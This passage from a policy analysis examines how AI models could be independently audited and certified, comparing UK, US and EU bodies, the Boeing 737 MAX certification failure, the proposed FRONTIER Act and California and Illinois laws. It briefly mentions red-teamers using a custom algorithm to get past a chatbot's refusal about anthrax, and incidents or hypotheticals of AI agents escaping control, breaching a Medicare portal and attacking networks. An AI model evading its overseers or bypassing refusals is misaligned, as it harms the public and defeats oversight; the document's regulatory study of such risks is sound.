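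The low figures are also a poor guide to what supervision costs. For company accounts, the study counts two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission who handle appointments and the budget at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It leaves out the board's own staff, who inspect the audit firms.

A survey of 11 people from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits gives a more useful estimate of how many people it would take to audit one major model within one to three years if the risks were high. A test by outside specialists, such as biologists, would take 10 to 100 people for a month. A test that uses special tools to draw out hidden abilities, such as deception, would take the same number. Judging the results would take another 3 to 20 people for a month.

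Suppose developers produce 20 major models or updates a year. On these figures, a public body that ran both tests on every model and judged the results would need between 38 and 367 full-time staff. If certifiers ran the tests, and the public body judged all the results but repeated the tests on only five models, it would need between 13 and 117. Neither range includes managers, lawyers or incident investigators. By this estimate, a hybrid could cut the number of public examiners by about two-thirds, but the public body would still need a substantial team.

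The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has such a team. It reports more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, and turning to a custom algorithm when the chatbot refused. The 2024 study would give this sort of test to a public body. But developers take part voluntarily, so one that disliked the results could stop cooperating.

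The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented as a "pro-innovation" successor to the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards and doesn't license or fine AI companies. CAISI received $10 million of the $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI work, according to a letter from U.S. House members (2026) asking for full funding. FedScoop (2026) reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI could use more resources. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) sets out a plan to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. That would pay for 112 experts if each cost $250,000 a year and none of the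 money went to computers.

The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to general-purpose models and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The office had more than 140 staff earlier in the year, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a Commission reply that Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI gave a lower figure for enforcement, about 35 people, in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. She wants them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The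 organisation Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The British institute has the examiners, and the EU office has the legal powers. Either could probably supervise certifiers and repeat a few of their tests if the lower estimates are right, but neither could run all the most demanding tests if the higher estimates are right.

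### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation ranks second in the study for public involvement, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has far more inspectors than any AI institute. Yet the FAA approved an aircraft with a fatal flaw after leaving much of the examination to the manufacturer's employees.

The FAA lets approved organisations do certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, a separate internal unit decides whether data from the company's ordinary engineers satisfy the FAA's rules, and the FAA supervises and audits the unit. Its members legally represent the FAA, but Boeing employs and pays them, as the aviation blog View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026) explains. The blog defends the arrangement by arguing that Boeing has the expertise, with at least 40,000 engineers to the FAA's roughly 400 certification engineers.

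The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new flight control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later adapted it for low speeds, which made a fairly mild system much more aggressive. A fault in a single sensor could set it off. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Eight of the 157 people on the second flight were US citizens. The harm from an American regulator's mistake therefore fell largely on people from other countries.

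The inquiries found that the FAA didn't know enough about the system it was approving. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had put too few specialists on the new design, and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) said the FAA was too little involved to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying the software. Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* similarly found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. World of Aviation reported that the FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees, although the table shows a total of 1,800 audit staff for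 the FAA.

Independence was a problem too. The international panel found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees acting for the FAA, and the inspector general found that the unit's structure didn't ensure their independence. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) went further, blaming regulatory capture, meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. Democratic staff wrote that report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee also found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests during the aircraft's recertification, so public examiners can come under a company's influence too.

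The FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The rules let a manufacturer reassess only the changed parts of an older design and any parts those changes affected, so nobody had to analyse how all the changes worked together. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of the international Joint Authorities Technical Review, warned that complying with every rule doesn't necessarily make a complex system safe. AI certifiers could easily make the same mistake. They might approve a model as a chatbot and, when the developer later gives it a command line, check only the new feature, although the danger comes from combining the two.

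The panel still concluded that delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is sufficiently involved (quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*). It also noted that the US had had only one airline passenger death in more than ten years.

### What changed, and how far the comparison goes

The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations from the Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office still lists two as open, including one to update the rule on changed designs. The most visible reform concerned a different stage of certification. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificate for each finished 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 after production problems. This final check confirms that an aircraft matches its approved design, so it can catch a badly fitted part but could not have caught the problem with MCAS, which was part of the approved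 design.

The FAA returned this power in stages. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks, and after eight months the agency found that the two sets of inspections produced comparable results. Boeing got the power back in full on 20 July 2026, according to the FAA (2026). View from the Wing reports that when FAA officials tried to restore the power earlier, in 2023, the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787.

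Boeing's delegates worked for the manufacturer, whereas a certifier in a hybrid regime would be a separate organisation, so the case is a poor guide to certifiers' independence. A certifier's employees don't depend on the developer for promotion, although the certifier may depend on it for fees. But an outsider starts with less knowledge. Boeing's unit worked alongside the engineers who designed the aircraft, while an AI certifier sees only what the developer shows it or what the law lets it demand. Aviation regulators can also measure safety by counting crashes.

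The comparison is most useful for understanding the regulator's position, since the FAA also depended on other people's reports about a complicated system. Hiring certifiers from outside the developer doesn't remove that dependence.

### What must the regulator be able to do itself?

The state needs people who can tell whether a certifier's method could have found the danger. A report may describe 5,000 attempts to misuse a model and still be worthless if all of them were in English or none gave the model any tools. Officials are unlikely to spot such flaws unless they have run similar tests themselves, which is why Stein and colleagues advise public institutes to build expertise by doing audits.

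The regulator also has to repeat some of the certifiers' work. The alternate weeks at Boeing are a useful precedent because they let the FAA compare its findings with those of its delegates. An AI regulator could choose a few models after the certifiers have reported and test them again with the same access the certifiers had. The comparison would be harder to interpret than at Boeing, where both sides checked aircraft against a fixed design. Two competent teams can get different results from testing the same model, and the regulator would have to find out why.

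The regulator needs a legal right to see the developer's systems and the certifier's working records. Stein and colleagues point to the Enron scandal, in which financial auditors withheld information. Developers should have to tell the regulator about significant changes to a system, such as those Boeing made to its MCAS flight-control software. A certifier's employees also need a way to contact officials directly if their managers or clients put pressure on them.

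Finally, the regulator must be able to take over a certifier's work. When the FAA took final certification of the 737 MAX away from Boeing, its own inspectors signed off on each new aircraft, so Boeing could keep delivering them. A regulator with no examiners would have to choose between leaving a bad certifier in place and stopping the work of every developer that relied on it.

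## How would licensed certifiers work under the proposed US FRONTIER Act?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would require the biggest AI developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). The Commerce Department would license the IVOs, and each would judge whether its client's safeguards are good enough. Oversight would be compulsory, as in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, but an IVO could only recommend changes and report violations. Unlike Ball's scheme, the bill would give developers no safe harbour in return.

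Congress hasn't passed the bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. By September, it had gone no further than referral to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). At the start of December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes, according to a Politico story that Lau, Frame and colleagues summarise in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). She has published a summary of her version but not the full text, so the July bill is the only complete version.

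Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January will expire. Democrats will then control both chambers, which probably helps Trahan, but a Republican president can still veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain for this reason.

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft also covered AI literacy, the workforce, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Some industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports, and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced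 AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors then turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, which leaves out the draft's protections for employees who report dangers but would let anyone report a serious incident to the Commerce Department in confidence.

### Which developers and which risks?

A developer's duties depend on how much computation it uses for training and on how much it earns and spends. The financial thresholds apply to the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

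| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model it releases; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
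| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Also hire an IVO for continuing assessment |

A developer has to pass both money thresholds to count as very large. A company that spent $30 billion on research and earned $1 billion would not need an IVO, however dangerous its models were.

The regulator would be an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This is a serious flaw because if developers keep getting more out of less computation, as DeepSeek did with R1, dangerous models will fall below 10²⁶ operations, and Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, praises it for staying flexible as the technology changes. Its testing methods are flexible in this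 way, but its coverage is much less so.

The IVO's work concerns only catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

- The model gives someone help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, and that help isn't publicly available.
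- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

An agent that disabled one hospital's computers and injured a dozen patients would not reach the threshold, but an IVO could still treat the event as evidence that the same agent might do something much worse.

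### When is a risk acceptable?

The bill requires the IVO to judge whether developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means safeguards good enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, even if some of that risk remains. The IVO must consider both the probability and the size of the benefits and the risks.

Suppose people expect a model to produce $50 billion in benefits a year, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that it will help someone kill 10,000 people. If we value each life at $10 million, the attack would cost $100 billion, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. The benefits are 50 times larger, so the model passes, even though most people would probably not accept a 1 percent annual chance of 10,000 deaths from one company's product.

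The standard also compares total benefits with total risk, so it doesn't test whether the developer could make the model safer at little cost. In the same example, a new safeguard that cost $10 million a year and halved the risk would prevent an expected $500 million in losses. The developer could decline to add it and still meet the standard, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A better rule would also require every safeguard that costs little compared with the harm it prevents.

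An IVO could avoid these results by giving extra weight to mass deaths, since the bill doesn't specify how to compare benefits with risks. Nor does it specify whose benefits count. A developer's customers may receive most of the benefits while other people bear much of the risk, and a simple total wouldn't show that difference.

The Act therefore divides the value judgment among three bodies. Congress would supply the general formula. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for assessments, which could include a maximum tolerable probability of a mass-casualty attack. The IVO would judge each developer. But the Act doesn't require the Under Secretary to set a number, and if there isn't one, the IVO, a private firm, would decide how many expected deaths to accept for a given amount of economic growth.

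Fathom welcomes the bill because it "sets one public standard" for both developers and their verifiers. Although the wording would be the same for everyone, two competent IVOs could disagree about the same model because one expected it to speed up cancer research and the other didn't. IVOs will mostly hire people who understand AI safety, and that expertise gives them no special ability to forecast medical or economic progress. An applicant for a licence must explain how it would assess safeguards, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to explain how it would estimate benefits.

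### Why could a developer pass one examination and fail the other?

A large developer must hire a third party every year for a compliance audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its own safety framework, describes any material deviations, and examines the company's internal controls. The auditor doesn't need a licence but must have relevant expertise. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

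A very large developer needs both this audit and the IVO's adequacy assessment. In that assessment, the IVO judges whether the framework and the company's governance, monitoring and response to detected risks achieve the acceptable level.

Suppose a developer's framework says staff will review a sample of its agents' activity within 30 days. Staff review every sample on time, so the auditor reports full compliance. The IVO points out that an agent can break into a foreign network in minutes, so a review a month later can't stop it.

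The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which should rule out the weakest promises. But a developer with $4 billion in revenue would never need a licensed third party to judge whether its framework was good enough. The framework would have to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess its safeguards, but the developer would choose which questions they answer.

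### One assessment from application to final report

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules. An applicant would then submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. The plan would also explain how the applicant would keep its tests and methods up to date, prescribe fixes and check that developers make them. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on the decision.

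King makes a good argument for preferring this arrangement to a statute full of technical standards. An IVO that finds a better way to test for biological risks could use it without waiting for Congress. But the Under Secretary's staff would have to be able to recognise a bad plan, and the bill itself neither specifies how many technical staff to hire nor provides money for them.

Very large developers would have to hire an IVO of their choice within a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for clients. The first adequacy report could come up to six months later. Even if everyone met the deadlines, two years could easily pass between the president signing the act and that report.

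Once hired, the IVO can demand any records, staff interviews and system access it reasonably needs. The developer may impose security and confidentiality rules if they are narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. If the developer significantly limits the IVO's access, the IVO must describe the limits in its report.

The IVO must report at least every six months, and more often if it judges that the risks require it. It might, for example, finish a report on 1 March and conclude that the developer monitors its agents too slowly.

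- **1 March:** The IVO sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hold back a final report that it dislikes.
- **By 15 March:** The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about each recommendation.
- **By 22 March:** The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- **By 31 March:** The developer sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report with the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report, which matters because freedom-of-information requests couldn't reach the version the government holds.

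The IVO would have to file an extra report within seven days if it decided that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid or that the developer had broken a promise. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or to check an IVO's findings. Officials could then compare the assessments. The bill gives them access to the IVO's report and supporting materials, but no express right to test the model themselves.

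The bill's biggest weakness is that the developer must reply to the IVO's recommendations but doesn't have to follow them, even if the IVO's opinion on 22 March is that the developer's plans are inadequate. The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or missing a deadline, but those fines don't cover poor safeguards. It could therefore reject every recommendation, file its paperwork on time and keep selling the model.

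The Under Secretary could narrow this gap. The bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". These might compel a developer to act, but the bill doesn't clearly set a fine for breaking them. The Under Secretary could also add the missing safeguard to the minimum requirements for all frameworks, since large developers can be fined for not complying with their frameworks. But writing a general rule takes time, and the dangerous model would remain in use in the meantime.

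### What happens in an emergency?

The government could stop a model only if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Suppose an IVO discovers on 1 June that a model can take over the control systems of power stations and that its developer has lost track of several agents running it. The IVO must contact the Secretary by 4 June. The Secretary can issue a provisional order after preliminarily judging that the danger is imminent. Normally the developer would first get notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip these steps if there isn't time.

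If the Secretary serves the order on 5 June, it takes effect at once. It can stop all work on the model or restrict a particular use, such as giving agents access to the internet. It also covers modified versions and, by default, later models trained largely on the original model's outputs. The developer has until 15 June to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

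The provisional order expires after 45 days at most, in this case on 20 July. To keep the model offline, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written explanation of the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. Disobeying the order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

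This is a reasonable procedure for a true emergency. It lets the government act within hours, then requires it to justify the decision to the developer and, if necessary, to a judge. It also leaves the power to close a business with the government rather than with private certifiers.

Cases that aren't emergencies are harder. An IVO might find that a model's safeguards would probably fail against a determined bioterrorist, but not know of anyone planning an attack. It's unclear whether this risk counts as imminent, because the bill defines an imminent risk only as one that is "present or impending". If it doesn't, the bill gives the Secretary no power to suspend the model, and no IVO could block its release. Advocates of a stronger public regulator would want the regulator to have the power to object before a model is released.

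### How could an IVO lose its licence?

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that its plan was misleading, that its methods had become obsolete, or that it had seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or failed to carry out its other duties.

An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified didn't achieve the acceptable level of mitigation. It could keep the licence by proving that it had identified the fault in a report and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer hadn't made the fix. In the March example, the IVO might have recommended an alarm that alerts staff as soon as an agent contacts an outside network. If the developer never installed the alarm and an agent later attacked a foreign power grid, the IVO could keep its licence. If the agent escaped through a flaw that the IVO had missed,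 the IVO would lose its licence, even if no other examiner would have found the flaw.

This gives IVOs a strong reason to look hard for faults. It's also the main sanction on a careless IVO, since the bill would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Fathom argues that competition among IVOs and the threat of revocation will keep oversight up to date with the science.

But the rule also rewards excessive caution. An IVO could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness and recommending a fix for each, which would make the few serious faults hard for officials to find. Like Ball's sanction, the rule might also be too harsh for officials to use, especially if only two IVOs had the necessary experts. The vague standard would make it easy for the Under Secretary to avoid revoking a licence by deciding that the model had been acceptable after all. An annual report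 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would at least show how many IVOs existed and whether they had enough capacity.

### Could states go further?

The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, third-party audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws that don't target AI developers. Their attorneys general could also request the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

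The bar protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, whatever its size, so it covers far more companies than the duties do. For example, a developer that had spent $800 million would be too small for a federal audit, but no state could introduce an audit of how it managed catastrophic risks.

Industry wants one set of rules for the whole country. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a debate on 1 December that conflicting state requirements are hardest on small businesses, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states need to respond to new risks and that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was objecting to the three-year restriction on state laws in the June draft. The restriction in the July bill has no end date,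 so his objection applies even more strongly to it.

Fiefia's bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. It died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would prohibit most of what the bill proposed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

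Trahan has since moved towards the states' position. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), her November summary would make the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive. Courts might then have to decide what "more protective" means. For example, a state might replace an IVO's twice-yearly tests with yearly tests by its own examiners, which might be better but less frequent. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement.

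### What would it do for people abroad?

The FRONTIER Act covers developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would include a foreign company that sells access to its model in the United States. It makes no special provision for such companies, so they wouldn't need a representative in the country, and a fine would have little effect on a company with no American assets. The bill also doesn't specify whether a foreign assessment could replace an IVO's.

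The definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention where the victims live, so an IVO would have to consider 51 deaths in Melbourne as well as 51 in Chicago. But the definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If a US federal agency lawfully used a model to attack another country's networks, the IVO's assessment wouldn't cover the resulting harm.

The Medicare breach was far too small to count as a catastrophe, but the bill might still have helped. IVOs would have to examine the risks of models that developers use only internally, including experimental models if they are large enough. The developer would also have to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so a report would have been due by 15 August, almost four weeks before the company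 emailed Australia. However, the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control.

That report would have gone to the Commerce Department. The bill does not require the department or the developer to warn a foreign government, and only American officials can order an extra assessment or suspend a model. Even a suspension would bind only the developer and anyone working with it, not someone in another country who had already downloaded the model's weights.

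## What have governments already adopted?

Congress hasn't passed the FRONTIER Act, but California, Illinois and the European Union already have laws on outside examination of AI. California has set rules for certifiers but doesn't require developers to hire one. Illinois will require developers to be audited. The EU uses private bodies to examine some specialised products and its own officials to examine the most capable models. Leading American developers have also made voluntary promises, some at the White House.

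### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 controls who may sell certain AI audits, and SB 813 lets the state recognise some auditors as IVOs. Neither law requires developers to have their systems audited, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. AB 1405 puts duties only on auditors, and SB 813 expressly leaves developers free to build and sell AI in California without an audit or an IVO.

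AB 1405 applies to "covered" audits, which check the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. One such law, SB 53 (2025), requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An auditor who checks whether OpenAI follows its framework would be doing a covered audit. A laboratory that tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen might not be doing one, because SB 53 doesn't require models to pass such a test.

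Other laws can still make an audit compulsory. SB 1119, which Newsom signed a day later, requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to the law firm WilmerHale's review on Mondaq (2026).

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires an auditor to supply its contact details, any professional certificates, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and an account of the standards and procedures it uses. The agency publishes this information but doesn't test the auditor's competence, so registration is much weaker than accreditation and closer to a public directory with a code of conduct.

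The code is fairly strict about conflicts of interest. An auditor can't have a financial or business relationship with the client that is likely to impair its judgment, though a reasonable audit fee doesn't count. It can't audit its own work, so a firm that designed a developer's monitoring system can't later audit that system. It also can't assign anyone who had a significant role in the subject of the audit as the client's employee during the previous 12 months.

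The rule about auditors leaving for a job with the client is weaker. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from doing so for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version only forbids them to seek or accept such a job during the audit, so an auditor can give a client a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must cover what the auditor examined, what it found, how the client could fix each problem, and whether the client followed its own safety rules. It must also describe anything the auditor couldn't check, including systems it couldn't reach. This information would be useful to the state, but AB 1405 doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone but the client. The auditor must keep a copy for ten years, and the agency can obtain records if somebody accuses the auditor of misconduct. If an honest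 auditor finds that a developer has switched off its alarms, AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to tell the state.

The agency can revoke a bad auditor's registration after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. It can also refer the case to the attorney general, while complaints about licensed accountants go to the state's Board of Accountancy. AB 1405 has no penalty for the developer. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53 by the developer, but must first learn of the violation.

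### IVOs in California

SB 813 offers auditors a second, optional status. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify its assessment methods, has enough technical expertise, and is independent of the companies it examines. An IVO may charge those companies a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example if an IVO lied in its application or had poor cybersecurity.

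An IVO could assess adequacy, since its expertise is in risk. But SB 813 doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, or even give a formula for one as the FRONTIER Act does, so two Californian IVOs could lawfully apply different limits to the same safeguards. The agency might narrow the difference through the working groups it must convene. These have to include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies would help write the criteria for their own examiners.

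Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers the IVO's methods and any changes in its governance or funding that could affect its independence. It doesn't have to include the IVO's findings about any developer.

BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected to building this system before policymakers had decided where independent verification was needed. It warned that the state could end up favouring particular tests while the methods were still immature, and that people would come to expect an IVO's involvement even where another kind of check made more sense. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". She sees the laws as groundwork for later audit requirements.

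There is a good case for California's approach of setting up IVOs before requiring developers to hire them, since that duty would be useless if no IVOs existed. But an IVO needs customers before it can pay for expensive specialists. The main thing SB 813 currently offers developers is some help in court, which doesn't guarantee the demand that Hadfield and Clark count on to attract investors.

### What is an audit worth in court?

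An early version of SB 813 offered developers much more. In that draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Ball was willing to accept much the same arrangement as a compromise on his safe harbour.

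Legislators dropped the presumption from the enacted law, which instead makes a company's having undergone an audit to a standard identified under SB 813 "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. If a hospital sues a developer whose AI agent deleted patient records, the developer can tell the court about its audit, the hospital can reply that the auditor missed an obvious danger, and the court decides how much the audit matters.

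A law firm's briefing on Mondaq calls the exact meaning of the phrase unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The phrase refers to the standard the auditor used, so an audit by a registered auditor that isn't an IVO might count equally. It also refers to having had an audit, not to having passed one. If a developer ignored an auditor's warnings, the report could easily help the victim more than the developer. That gives developers a reason to fix what auditors find, but it could also discourage those with weak safeguards from commissioning an audit.

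### The executive order

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency must now publish its IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires, and complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The Mondaq briefing also gives the December date, but mentions May for the registry as well. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in January 2029 because the statute fixes that date.

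Newsom called the policy a "first in America" in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*. WilmerHale, however, counts California as the third state with a law on independent verification of AI, after Connecticut and Virginia. The Mondaq briefing says only that California is the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits.

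The order also told state officials to consult national experts and recommend changes to the law by 16 November. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists four proposals for them to consider:

- Frontier developers would have to let an IVO work inside their laboratories and carry out regular audits.
- Developers would have to get their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified, using standards that an IVO considers adequate.
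- Developers would have to build a "kill switch" for frontier models, and an IVO would keep checking that it worked.
- The state would count more loss-of-control incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, as critical safety incidents.

The first two proposals would bring California's optional system much closer to a regulatory market. The governor appointed Gillian Hadfield, who helped invent that model, as one of four outside advisers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The second proposal could also leave private bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, unless the agency sets its own limit.

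Newsom conceded that "kill switch" means different things to different people. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down completely, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). A switch at OpenAI could have stopped the agent in the Medicare portal if anyone had been watching, but no switch would stop a model running from copied weights.

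The fourth proposal may matter most to people in other countries. SB 53 currently treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Medicare breach caused no known injury, so OpenAI could have argued that this part of the law did not require it to report the breach. A broader definition would bring such cases to California's attention, although California would still need a duty or a regular practice of informing Australia.

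The order does not enact any of these proposals, and the legislature would have to pass any change to the statutes. The original laws are also only starting to take effect. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, so California had no IVOs operating under it in December 2026.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028, a step California avoided. Careless developers covered by the law can't opt out the way they could under a voluntary scheme.

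The audits will reveal more if auditors assess whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, rather than only whether the developer follows its own rules. Because the audits are yearly, they may also catch problems late. An auditor who visited every January would not have seen the records of the Medicare breach until about five months after OpenAI discovered it. Yearly audits are better suited to lasting problems, such as a monitoring team that is too small or managers who routinely overrule it.

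A developer operating in both Illinois and California may be able to use the same audit in both states. Under SB 813, California's agency must accept, as far as practicable, reports that a company prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere, provided they meet California's own requirements. A developer could therefore present an Illinois audit in a California court if the auditor used a standard that California has identified.

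### Notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act makes limited use of private certifiers, which it calls notified bodies. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices or lifts, or has one of a list of sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. For nearly all the listed uses, the developer checks its own system. The main exception is remote face recognition and other biometric systems, whose developers need a notified body unless they have fully applied EU-approved standards or specifications. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority acts as the notified body.

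Regulated products follow the procedures in existing product law. A company that makes an AI system for reading X-rays will usually need a notified body to assess it, because medical devices of that kind already need this.

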